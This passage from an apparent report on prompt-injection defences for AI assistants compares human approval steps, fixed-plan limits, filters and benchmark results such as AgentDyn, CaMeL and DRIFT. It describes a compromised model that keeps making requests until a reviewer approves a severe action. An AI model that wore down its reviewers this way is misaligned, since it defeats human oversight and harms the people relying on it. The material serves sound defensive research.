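Aljumaily and colleagues studied approval only in simulation, so the 2 and 12 successful attacks above occurred without it. They assumed that a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests at first, and fewer when tired or asked repeatedly. With the strictest policy alone, a fully compromised model achieved some unauthorised effect in 23.1% of cases. This fell to 8.7% when the reviewer was asked about even minor actions whenever the assistant had read untrusted text, which required about 0.6 approval requests per ordinary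 task. Reviewing only the most dangerous actions didn't help, because the monitor already blocked them.

With a reviewer and no monitor, the compromised model always got a severe action approved eventually, because it could keep making requests. A reviewer who never tires and always catches 90% of bad requests still has a 90% chance of approving at least one of 22. Rejecting every request after the first in each task reduced the rate of severe actions to 17.3%. The figures depend on the assumptions about the reviewer, but any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes is vulnerable to an attacker with unlimited requests.

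How well approval works also depends on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer can't tell that a neatly written pressure report is false without checking the readings. Amer and colleagues argue that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to refuse, and that an approval step alone provides none of these.

### Which tasks can bear the limits?

Strict limits suit tasks whose steps are known in advance. The first three rows below adapt examples from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

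| Task | Suitable limit | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customers to an order or a settings page | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions | Make the model choose the wrong item |
| Find this month's invoices and send them to accounts | A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no | Get a file wrongly counted as an invoice |
| Send today's schedule to a named manager | The assistant fixes its plan before it reads the calendar | Change the text of the message |
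| Summarise an email | The assistant has no tools for taking action | Distort the summary |

The limits hardly reduce the usefulness of these tasks, but they do little to make the summary accurate, so it could still include a compliment to the caterer.

Defences reduce task completion much more when the assistant has to discover the next step as it goes. For instance, it may have to log in before it can pay on a shopping site, and then fetch a one-time code from an email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks, all of which require such changes of plan and contain helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL let no attacks through on any of the four models in the main comparison, but it also completed none of the tasks. GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence and 30% with DRIFT, a defence that can revise its plan during a task. DRIFT let through 0.8% of attacks.

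CaMeL scored zero partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which removed one way for a restricted assistant to continue. CaMeL's good score on AgentDojo also reflects the choice of tasks, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. A company should therefore estimate how much of its own work can follow a fixed plan before it relies on either score.

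Filters didn't solve this problem. With ProtectAI v2, every model in the main comparison completed less than 2% of the tasks, because the filter couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from attacks. SecAlign, the version of Llama with extra training against injections, completed 55% of the tasks but let through 9.0% of attacks, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

A company can sometimes divide an open-ended task so that the strict limits apply only where mistakes could do serious harm. For example, an assistant with no access to the company's files or accounts could search the web freely for a new caterer and give a person three names and prices. The person would then make the booking. A hostile web page could still get a bad caterer onto the list, but it couldn't cause the assistant to pay one.
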